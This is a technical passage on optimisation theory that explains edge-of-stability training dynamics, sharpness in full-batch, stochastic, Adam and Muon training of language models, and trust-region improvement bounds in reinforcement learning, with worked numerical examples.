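Cohen and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2021. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to classify 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. Its activation function was smooth, so kinks did not affect the results.

Under squared-error loss with η = 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, but it never reached the stability threshold of 2/η = 600. This tendency of sharpness to rise during training is called progressive sharpening.

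With η = 0.01, the sharpness did reach its threshold of 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, each swing larger than the last, just as on a quadratic loss. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but the loss spiked after about 215 steps. Training did not diverge, however. The loss resumed falling, with further rises along the way, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

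The pattern held across a range of learning rates. Cohen and colleagues reproduced it in eleven image networks, each under squared-error and cross-entropy loss, and in further tests that included a small transformer. With heavy-ball momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous update, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness rose to that value instead.

The descent lemma requires the curvature along each step to stay below 2/η, but at the edge of stability the sharpness is already above 2/η where the step begins. A finite smoothness constant L may well exist, but η is not below 2/L. The lemma therefore does not guarantee that the loss will fall, and on many steps it rises. Cohen and colleagues point out that this also rules out the monotone decrease that Zhang and colleagues derived from (L0, L1)-smoothness, at least for full-batch training at practical learning rates.

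A sharpness above the threshold does not force the loss up on any particular step, because the step may hardly move in the steepest direction. The directional smoothness D, which the tightest version defines from the step's actual result, settles the matter exactly:

f(new) − f(old) = −η(1 − ηD/2)‖∇f‖²

The loss falls when D is below 2/η and rises when D is above it. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* notes that if a loss first falls and then oscillates, D must climb to 2/η and oscillate there, "almost by definition". The definition of sharpness does not force it to do the same, so the measurements of sharpness are more informative.

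### Lowering the learning rate helps only for a while

Lowering η raises the threshold, but when Cohen and colleagues tried this, it restored the lemma's condition only temporarily. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled near 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

A small enough learning rate can avoid the regime for a whole run. For one standard image network, a VGG with batch normalisation, Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow numerically and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A stable learning rate would therefore need to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished in 329 steps at η = 0.16, so the guarantee would require about fifty times as much computation.

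One can also shrink η as the sharpness grows. Cohen and colleagues tested the textbook choice, 1 divided by the current sharpness, and the loss fell at each step. But training was much slower than with η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss. Developers can therefore get step-by-step descent if they accept slower training, but they ordinarily give it up for speed.

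### When sharpness rises less, or falls

Progressive sharpening is a strong tendency with several known exceptions. Under cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training. With two classes, the loss contributes a factor of p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability of the correct answer. That factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the loss flattens as the network becomes confident in correct answers. In some networks with batch normalisation and squared-error loss, the sharpness starts very high, drops steeply and never returns to its initial level. In networks with ReLU units, instability sometimes sets in when the sharpness is slightly below 2/η, perhaps because of the kinks in the ReLU function.

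Shallow networks and easy or small datasets produce less sharpening, and for these a learning rate small enough to be stable can still be reasonable. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced the effects of depth and dataset size in a linear network with one neuron per layer. They proved bounds on its final sharpness using a measure of how hard the dataset is to fit. The effect of width is less clear. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks under cross-entropy, but Yoo and colleagues found no clear trend under squared error.

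Very low learning rates can also leave a network flatter than it began. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, found this in large-batch runs of 200,000 steps, but the loss had barely fallen, so these runs avoided the edge mainly because the networks learned little. Another exception is adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that sharpness then rises at first and later oscillates with a downward trend.

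Nobody has a full explanation of progressive sharpening. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, from certain starting points, the sharpness of a very small classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites proofs for deep linear networks but says there is still no quantitative account for realistic networks. A developer therefore cannot calculate in advance how sharp a new model will become and has to measure it.

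### Why training does not diverge

Unlike a quadratic's curvature, the curvature of a neural network's loss varies with the parameters. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that gradient descent's oscillations push the parameters towards regions of lower curvature.

Suppose the parameters are swinging around a central point w along the steepest direction u, a vector of length 1, and are currently a distance x from the centre. Let S be the sharpness at w. Expanding the gradient around w gives

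∇f(w + xu) ≈ ∇f(w) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second comes from the Hessian, since Hu = Su. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, because S is the curvature along u and the third derivatives describe how that curvature changes.

Gradient descent multiplies all this by −η. The second term becomes −ηxSu, which overshoots the centre and sends the parameters to the other side, so its sign alternates from step to step. The third becomes

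−(η/2)x²∇S

Because x² is positive on both sides of the centre, this push always points towards lower sharpness. Doubling the swing makes the push four times as strong.

Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two quantities: the displacement x, and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. They define α = −∇f · ∇S, the rate at which following the gradient raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². Then, approximately,

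x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2)

While x is small, y grows by ηα per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y is positive, each swing in x is larger than the last. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until y is negative. The swings then shrink and the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization.

Their proof applies while α stays positive and only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, but in practice several eigenvalues often reach it together. The proof also needs the higher-order terms to stay small, which is not guaranteed. The smaller x is when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the longer the swings take to grow and the further the sharpness overshoots. Consistent with this, Yoo and colleagues found that in their one-neuron-per-layer network, the sharpness at which the correction began depended on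 the computer's numerical precision, and at high precision the loss could diverge. Rounding errors may have provided the small initial displacement that let the correction begin in time.

### A worked run

The two-weight loss from the previous section, f = ½(ab − 1)², is simple enough to follow step by step. Start at (5, 0.21) with η = 0.1. The output ab is 1.05, so the loss is only 0.00125, but the sharpness is about 25 and the stability threshold is 20. Each step applies

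a_new = a − 0.1b(ab − 1)

b_new = b − 0.1a(ab − 1)

| Step | a | b | Loss | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.000 | 0.210 | 0.00125 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 5.001 | 0.251 | 0.033 | 25.1 |
| 8 | 4.983 | 0.457 | 0.82 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 4.891 | 0.749 | 3.55 | 25.5 |
| 11 | 4.691 | −0.553 | 6.47 | 23.7 |
| 12 | 4.492 | 1.134 | 8.38 | 23.9 |
| 13 | 4.028 | −0.705 | 7.37 | 18.7 |
| 14 | 3.758 | 0.842 | 2.34 | 16.0 |
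| 15 | 3.575 | 0.029 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 3.578 | 0.349 | 0.031 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 3.571 | 0.281 | 0.0000013 | 12.8 |

At first each step multiplies the error ab − 1 by about −1.5, so the loss grows by a factor of about 2.25. The loss rises for twelve steps in a row, to roughly 6,700 times its starting value. A developer who stopped at step 12 would have a network that outputs 5.1 where the right answer is 1. After that the loss falls at every step, and from step 18 it is below its starting value.

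The push on the sharpness can be seen in how a changes. For a given a, the right value of b is 1/a, so let x be the error in b, with b = 1/a + x. Each step then changes a by exactly −η(x + ax²). The −ηx term alternates in sign and largely cancels over successive steps. The remaining term, −ηax², matches the general formula −(η/2)x²∇S, because the curvature along b is a², which has slope 2a along a. At the start, x is 0.01 and this term lowers a by only 0.00005. By step 12, x is 0.91 and the term lowers a by 0.37 in one step, enough to bring the sharpness below 20.

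Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η, as *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) notes, but it can settle at one well below that limit. This run ends at a sharpness of 12.8, whereas full-sized networks tend to finish just under the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, observe that simple problems like this one often leave such a gap. Here the swings are still very large when the sharpness drops below 20, so they keep reducing it. The example also has no progressive sharpening to raise the sharpness again, so it goes through the cycle only once.

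Recovery depends on the learning rate. From the same starting point with η = 0.2, the swings grow too fast for the correction to stop them, and the loss reaches tens of millions by the seventh step. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes Liang and Montúfar's result that, for this family of losses, each starting point has its own critical learning rate above which gradient descent fails to reach any minimum. They also show that the dynamics are chaotic at large step sizes.

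Several proofs now cover convergence in this regime. *Product-Stability* (2026) treats losses that depend on two parameters only through their product, when training starts near a minimum slightly sharper than 2/η. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) proves convergence in a classification setting where the sharpness exceeds the threshold. These theorems concern where training ends up, so they are compatible with a run like the one in the table, where each of the first twelve updates makes the model worse.

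### Predicting the average path

The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore set out to predict the smooth path that remains after averaging the swings away, which they call the central flow (*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, 2024).

With one unstable direction, the derivation starts from the same expansion of the gradient. Averaged over time, x is zero and the alternating term disappears, but x² has a positive average, σ². The averaged parameters therefore move according to

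dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + (σ²/2)∇S(w)]

The central-flow argument determines σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so σ² must be just large enough to cancel progressive sharpening. This gives σ² = 2α/β, which is also the value of x² at which the sharpness stops rising in the equations of Damian and colleagues. The resulting path follows the gradient, minus any component that would increase the sharpness. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

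The central flow's predictions were accurate in several kinds of network. In one test, a vision transformer was trained at η = 0.01. Its largest eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real parameters throughout and also predicted the size of the swings in each unstable direction. Gradient flow, which ignores the swings, drifted steadily away from the real parameters.

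Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, but the network does not follow that path. Its parameters oscillate around the flow, and when one direction is unstable, their average loss exceeds the flow's loss by about σ²/η, where σ is the typical size of the oscillations. If η = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, the excess is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The network's predictions on individual examples also jump from step to step, while the flow's predictions change steadily. A developer who saves the model at a particular step gets one of the oscillating points.

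The evidence that the flow matches real training is also empirical. The flow is derived informally, with no proven bound on how far real training can depart from it, and a safe-update guarantee would need one. The flow is less accurate at larger learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Small errors can also build up over a long run, more often with cross-entropy than with squared error.

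### Large steps without global smoothness

A different approach drops the fixed learning rate and checks each step before accepting it. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, assume only segment smoothness: from each point, the gradient must change at a bounded rate along the straight line that the step would follow, for at least some distance. Their method tries a step and accepts it if

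f(new) ≤ R − cη‖∇f‖²

where c is a small constant and R is a reference value at least as high as the current loss. If the trial step fails, the method halves η until it passes. If it passes, the method keeps doubling η to find roughly the largest step that still does.

When R is the current loss, every accepted step must reduce the loss. This gives a safe-update guarantee for the training loss without a smoothness constant, but in the experiments the sharpness kept rising and the steps kept shrinking. When R is instead a weighted average of the current and earlier losses, some steps may raise the loss. Galli and colleagues found that this version took much larger steps and ran at the edge of stability from the start of training.

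The averaged rule still prevents the loss from exceeding its starting value, because every accepted loss lies below the average, which can therefore only fall. In the worked run, there are no earlier losses to average at (5, 0.21), so the rule rejects the step with η = 0.1. It accepts η = 0.05, which cuts the loss from 0.00125 to about 0.00008. But this limit is weak when a developer starts fine-tuning on a new task, because the starting loss may be high. The model can then improve a great deal and lose much of that improvement without breaking the rule.

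Galli and colleagues also prove that the gradient's length tends to zero. The theorem requires a loss with a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. It also requires that the parameters with a loss no higher than the starting loss form a closed and bounded set. Even ½(ab − 1)² fails this condition because its set of minima is unbounded, though an L2 penalty on the weights would fix this. Galli and colleagues leave open whether a version of their assumption is enough for stochastic gradient descent.

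A theorem can correctly guarantee that the gradient will vanish even when the model learns nothing. In some runs on image classification with K classes, large steps quickly took the network to a region where the sharpness was exactly 2/K, the lowest value possible under the squared-error loss used. The gradient there was almost zero, up to 99% of the units in at least one layer were silent, and the network's accuracy was no better than guessing. These were saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Keeping the step size below K made several of the failed runs succeed.

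### Some examples gain and others lose

These results all concern the average loss over the training data. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edge of stability speeds up learning on some kinds of examples and slows it on others.

They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared-error loss. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies. One continued at η = 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. For the other, they halved η, which doubled the threshold and kept that copy below the edge until its sharpness rose to the new threshold. They compared the copies at equal values of η times the number of steps, so that both had covered the same nominal distance.

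They tracked four groups of 50 training images: typical ones, ambiguous ones near the boundary between the classes, images altered to be very unusual, and typical images with the wrong label. At the edge, the loss fell faster on the unusual and mislabelled images and more slowly on the typical and ambiguous ones. These results were medians over five random starts. The trade-off also appeared with other architectures and optimisers, though it weakened as the number of classes grew.

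Self-stabilization accounts for this. On average, the swings add a movement of −η(α/β)∇S to each step, which to first approximation changes the loss ℓ of any one group by −η(α/β)∇ℓ · ∇S. This lowers the group's loss if that loss falls in the direction of lower sharpness, and raises it if the loss rises in that direction. In the experiments, the unusual images benefited because their combined gradient pointed along the steepest direction. When Kwag and colleagues altered those images by the same amount but in random directions, the gradient lost that alignment and the advantage largely disappeared. Under cross-entropy loss, the network soon became confident about the unusual images, so their gradients shrank and the advantage shifted to the mislabelled ones.

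A guarantee that the average loss falls over many steps therefore does not apply to each part of the data. If the examples that matter for safety make up a small share of the training set, their loss can stall or rise while the average falls. A developer who wants a guarantee on the loss for those examples has to state and check it separately.

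## How curvature behaves when language models are trained

Developers train language models on a small random batch of text at each step, rather than with full-batch gradient descent. They also use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient before applying it. Both practices change which curvature matters and what threshold to compare it with. Cohen and colleagues limited their 2/η result to full-batch training and noted that training with small batches leads to lower sharpness.

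### Noise from small batches

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its data fall into two batches with losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ². The average loss is θ², whose curvature is 2. With a learning rate of η = 0.9, the stability threshold 2/η is about 2.2, so full-batch gradient descent converges. A step on the first batch alone multiplies θ by 0.1, and a step on the second multiplies it by −1.7. If training picks a batch at random each time, the expected loss grows by 45% per step, because rare runs that draw the second batch many times in a row dominate the average. Yet a typical run converges, because one step on each batch multiplies θ by −0.17 in total. Stability on average therefore differs from stability in a typical run, and a guarantee about one need not hold for the other. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to make this distinction.

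Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a version of sharpness that takes the batches into account. For each batch B, let g be the gradient and H the Hessian of that batch's own loss. Then

Batch Sharpness = average of gᵀHg ÷ average of ‖g‖²

In the example, this is (1³ + 3³)/(1² + 3²) = 2.8, which is above the threshold even though the ordinary sharpness is below it. Steep batches contribute more because they have both larger gradients and more curvature.

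Andreyev and Beneventano trained small image networks with stochastic gradient descent. Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried, while the sharpness of the full loss levelled off at a lower value, which was lowest for the smallest batches. Batch noise makes any run oscillate, even where the loss is nearly flat. To tell which oscillations came from curvature, they raised the learning rate or shrank the batch partway through training. This only made the oscillations larger if Batch Sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, but once it had, the loss spiked before the run settled again. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that training with momentum also reaches an edge of stability, in a way that depends on batch size.

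Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness stops short. Noise keeps the parameters swinging along the steepest direction, and the swings push them towards lower sharpness, as in full-batch self-stabilization. Let x be the displacement in that direction, y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and τ² the variance of the batch noise there. Then, approximately,

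average of x² after the step = (1 + ηy)² × average of x² before it + η²τ²

The noise term is positive, so the swings can hold a steady size only if y is negative. Their average square must also equal 2α/β, where the push cancels progressive sharpening (α and β are the quantities in Damian and colleagues' equations). Solving for y gives

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβτ²/(4α)

Doubling the batch size halves τ², which halves the gap. The formula matched measurements on small image networks. Its proof, like that of Damian and colleagues, assumes that only one direction is near the threshold.

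A developer who finds that the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η cannot conclude that training is stable. The sharpness may be below 2/η only because noise is already moving the parameters erratically.

### Curvature after Adam's rescaling

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. β₁ and β₂ are fixed settings, unrelated to the β above. The common variant AdamW also shrinks each weight by a small fraction ηγ at every step, which is called weight decay.

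Dividing by √v gives relatively larger steps to parameters whose recent gradients have been small. For a single parameter, the curvature that governs stability is therefore the ordinary curvature divided by √v. With many parameters, it is the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled in the same way, the preconditioned sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive its stability threshold:

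(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With the usual β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 37,998, so it depends heavily on momentum and hardly at all on weight decay.

Staying under this threshold keeps the parameters from diverging on a fixed quadratic, but it does not guarantee that the loss falls at every step. Momentum can carry the parameters past the minimum and raise the loss, however small the curvature is.

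### Critical sharpness, up to seven billion parameters

Measuring preconditioned sharpness requires many products with the Hessian, and the fast attention code used in large training runs often lacks the second derivatives these products need. Kalra and colleagues avoid the Hessian by measuring critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next update would raise the loss. To find it, they double or halve a trial rate until the loss after the update crosses the current loss, then narrow the interval by bisection. After the first measurement, this usually takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss but not its gradients.

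Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the direction of the update. For gradient descent on a quadratic, it is a weighted average of the curvatures. If the curvatures are 20 and 1 and the gradient points equally along both, critical sharpness is 10.5, while the sharpness is 20. Critical sharpness can also miss early sharpening. In an image network trained with full batches, it barely changed while the sharpness rose, then jumped to the threshold.

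Preconditioned sharpness and critical sharpness agreed better in small GPT-style models trained with AdamW. Kalra and colleagues warmed up the learning rate, held it constant, and then lowered it. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but oscillated below the threshold.

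They then measured saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model. Its developers pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens with a slowly falling learning rate, then trained it on another 50 billion tokens of selected text while lowering the rate to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the second stage. Progressive sharpening therefore occurs at this scale, though the rise alone does not show that the model was at the edge of stability.

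Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found further evidence that the learning rate controls the rise in sharpness. As a proxy for sharpness, they added random noise to the weights of five pretrained models and measured how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with a constant learning rate for most of training. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is correlational, but Cohen and colleagues' full-batch experiment makes a causal link more likely, because lowering the learning rate there made sharpness start rising at once.

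### Simulating the quadratic model at 3,000 checkpoints

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of the question, covering over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pre-training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. Because of batch noise, no simple formula in the sharpness gives the stability limit, so Cai and colleagues estimated it by simulation. At each checkpoint they froze Adam's rescaling, replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation, and continued training on the approximation at a range of learning rates. They took the lowest rate at which the parameters diverged as their estimate of the critical rate, and counted the checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if this estimate was close to the learning rate actually in use.

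Without a correction, the simulation diverges at every learning rate because the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with curvature −c, each gradient step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc. If ηc = 0.1, the displacement grows by a factor of nearly 14,000 in 100 steps. Halving the learning rate only delays that growth until about step 195. The real network remains stable because its loss does not curve downwards indefinitely. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity and observed it throughout their runs. After warm-up, the strongest negative curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest positive curvature.

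To isolate the effect of positive curvature, the experiment used a penalty on distance from the checkpoint, just strong enough to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. The penalty raises every other eigenvalue by the same amount, so the estimated critical rate is slightly too low.

With this correction, many checkpoints turned out to be at the edge of stability. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate used in training and diverged at 1.2 times. Runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04 went well past the edge, with a critical rate that averaged about a tenth of the rate in use. Such high rates also led to a worse final loss.

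Lowering the learning rate could take training out of the edge-of-stability regime. After a moderate cut, the critical rate sometimes fell back to the new training rate, and training returned to the edge of stability, but after a large enough cut the critical rate stayed well above the training rate for the rest of the run.

In these tests, the edge of stability also disappeared at small batch sizes. With 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, training stayed near the edge for much of the constant-learning-rate phase. Below a certain batch size, the simulations after early training remained stable at every learning rate tested. Across five datasets, this threshold tended to be higher where training could use large batches without hurting final performance.

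### A dispute about small batches

Meterez and colleagues dispute the finding about small batches. They point out that Cai and colleagues' simulations lasted at most 50 steps, which covers very little text when batches are small. Their own simulations used a 150-million-parameter model, ran for up to 10% of the training budget, and changed the batch size as well as the learning rate. They found the model within a factor of two of a stability limit at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. For the two smaller sizes, the limit depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which suggests that noise was the cause. At 1,024 it depended on the learning rate alone, as in full-batch training.

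Both results may be right over their own time spans, since a small-batch run could be safe from divergence for 50 steps but not for 5,000. Meterez and colleagues also had to correct the longer simulations by leaving out the 1% of sequences with the most extreme rescaled curvature, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

The teams also disagree about negative curvature. In the rescaled Hessian, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64, and much larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is units that are almost never active, because their tiny v inflates any curvature. The teams used different weight decay and different memory lengths for v, but it is unclear whether these differences explain the discrepancy.

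How well a quadratic approximation predicts real training depends mostly on when the prediction starts. Meterez and colleagues compared the fall in loss predicted by a quadratic without negative curvature with the real fall, in training where the learning rate declined over the run. A prediction started a tenth of the way through training stayed within 10% of the real fall for at most 0.3% of the training budget. One started nine tenths of the way through stayed that close for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest span tested. With a constant learning rate, the match was very poor.

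### What changes under Muon

For gradient descent with learning rate η on a one-parameter quadratic, three things happen together at a curvature of 2/η: the parameter reaches the limit of stability, a step leaves the loss unchanged, and each step reverses the last. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these no longer happen together under Muon, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that stretches all the gradient's directions equally. The paper mainly studies Muon without momentum, in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters.

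Sharpness still saturates when language models are trained. In the 130-million-parameter runs, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon's updates approached 2/η while the learning rate η was constant. Curvature along the actual update was much lower and stayed near a different boundary, 2ρ/η, where the expected change in loss over one step is zero. Here ρ is the fraction of the largest possible first-order fall in loss that remains after batch noise disturbs the update. Successive updates were almost perpendicular, rather than opposite, without momentum (median cosines between −0.048 and −0.032) and pointed in mostly similar directions with it (median cosine 0.71).

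Language-model training can therefore make steady progress even though the expected gain at a given step is close to zero and sometimes negative. Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through a run. At first, each step was expected to raise the loss. After 1,000 steps, the expected change was back near zero, and after the schedule lowered the rate at the end, this run had a lower validation loss than one that had kept the original rate. A rule that rejected every step expected to raise the loss would have blocked the better schedule.

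### Loss spikes

In some large training runs, the loss jumps abruptly and then recovers. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) examined models with 7 to 546 billion parameters. The largest had prominent spikes but recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps without intervention. A 65-billion-parameter model had milder instabilities, and the two smallest models had no explosive divergence. The paper attributes the instability to the Adam optimizer.

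*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced loss spikes on ½x², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss for any learning rate η below 2, but Adam spiked at far lower rates. Adam divides its steps by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients, so the rescaled curvature is 1/√v. With β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, Adam should become unstable when η/√v exceeds 38, and the spikes began at about that value for every learning rate tested.

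The cause is that v responds too late. As training succeeds, gradients shrink, v decays and the rescaled curvature rises past the threshold. The gradient then starts to grow, but v can rise only when g² exceeds v. If g is a hundredth of √v when the instability begins, the gradient must grow a hundredfold before v can rise, and on this loss function that means the loss grows 10,000-fold. In one run, the rescaled curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. With a smaller β₂, v responds quickly and the loss only oscillates.

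The rescaled curvature largely accounts for these spikes, which the curvature of the loss alone does not explain. In a small network, Bai and colleagues saw the ordinary sharpness level off while the preconditioned (rescaled) sharpness kept rising. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, and the loss jumped at step 184, when the rescaled curvature along the gradient crossed it too. They found the same crossing at a spike in a 187-million-parameter language model, where lowering β₂ made spikes rarer. Their proof covers only the one-parameter case, and they expect the shape of the loss to also contribute in large models. Andreyev and Beneventano describe how a chance series of unusually sharp batches can also set off a jump.

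### What a guarantee can assume about curvature

Whether a quadratic model stays accurate over many steps is a separate question from whether each step lowers the loss. The descent lemma requires only an upper limit on the curvature along the step, so it still holds where the curvature is negative. On the loss −½x² with η = 0.1, a step from x = 1 goes to 1.1 and lowers the loss by 0.105, slightly more than the 0.1 predicted from the slope. The edge of convexity undermines proofs that use one fixed quadratic to predict a long run, for example to limit how far the parameters will move. Batch noise or momentum can make a step raise the loss even where the quadratic is exact.

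For much of pre-training at high learning rates, the positive curvature is at or beyond the stability limit, so curvature-based guarantees don't apply to each step. The curvature is more likely to be below the limit late in training, after a large cut in the learning rate.

Fine-tuning at a low rate may also meet the condition, but how low the rate must be depends on the model's sharpness at the end of pre-training. Suppose plain gradient descent holds the sharpness at 2,000 with η = 0.001, and the sharpness then climbs to 8,000 as η falls to 0.0001. Fine-tuning at 0.0001 has a threshold of 20,000 and is stable. Fine-tuning at 0.0005 has a threshold of 4,000 and is unstable, even though the model tolerated twice that rate earlier. In a related result, Rofin and colleagues found that at a fixed high fine-tuning rate, checkpoints from after the learning-rate decay lost more of their general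 abilities than earlier ones did.

Even if the condition holds at one checkpoint, sharpness can rise again during fine-tuning. Galli and colleagues avoid relying on curvature by testing each step before accepting it, but the test covers only the text on which the developer computes the loss.

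## Trust-region bounds: limiting how far a policy moves

Safe-update proofs in reinforcement learning limit how much the policy changes, rather than starting from the curvature of a loss, to show that the return, the expected total reward, will not fall. Write π(a|s) for the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Many proofs also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the return effectively covers about 100 steps.

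### The performance difference identity

Let V(s) be the expected future reward when the old policy acts from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity when the first action is a. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Its average over the old policy's choices is zero in every state.

Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that these advantages account exactly for the difference in return J between any two policies:

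J(new) − J(old) = average, over runs of the new policy, of Σ γᵗA(s_t, a_t)

The proof is a telescoping sum. On average, A(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at step t. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over the steps cancels every V except the first, leaving the run's discounted reward minus V(s_0). This difference averages to J(new) − J(old).

Evaluating the identity requires runs of the new policy, which aren't available before that policy is chosen. Training methods therefore use a surrogate objective, S, which averages the old policy's advantages over the actions the new policy would take in the states the old policy visited. They can estimate S from recorded data alone by multiplying each recorded advantage by the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

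Suppose an answer has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are "yes". The old policy outputs "yes" 50% of the time at each token, and the new one 60% of the time. Without discounting, the expected return rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. The surrogate estimates a gain of 0.05 from each token, or 0.10 in total. This is 0.01 too low because the first token is "yes" 60% of the time under the new policy, but the surrogate uses the old policy's 50% when it weights the second token's gain. The error is the product of two changes of 0.1, so it shrinks quadratically as the policies get closer, like the drift term in the descent lemma.

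### The improvement bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) bounded this error for any two policies in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. They measured the distance between policies by total variation, which is half the sum of |p − q| over all actions, where p and q are the probabilities the two policies give an action. This equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. Let α be the largest total variation in any state, and ε the largest absolute value of the advantage.

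In any one state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αε in size, because the old policy's average is zero and the update moves at most α of the probability between actions. Now run the two policies side by side with shared randomness, so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. After t steps they have parted ways with probability at most αt. Replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's therefore changes the average at step t by at most 2 × 2αε × αt = 4εα²t. The discounted sum of t is γ/(1 − γ)², which gives

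J(new) ≥ J(old) + S − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

The old policy has S = 0 and no penalty. A new policy that maximises S minus the penalty must score at least zero, so its return is at least as high as the old policy's.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is about 4. S can be at most 2αε/(1 − γ), which is 2, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement from any update of that size. Even with S at its maximum, α must stay below about 0.005 for the bound to guarantee any improvement, and the largest gain it can guarantee in one update is about 0.25. With γ = 0.999, the penalty at α = 0.01 is about 400.

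### Where smoothness comes back in

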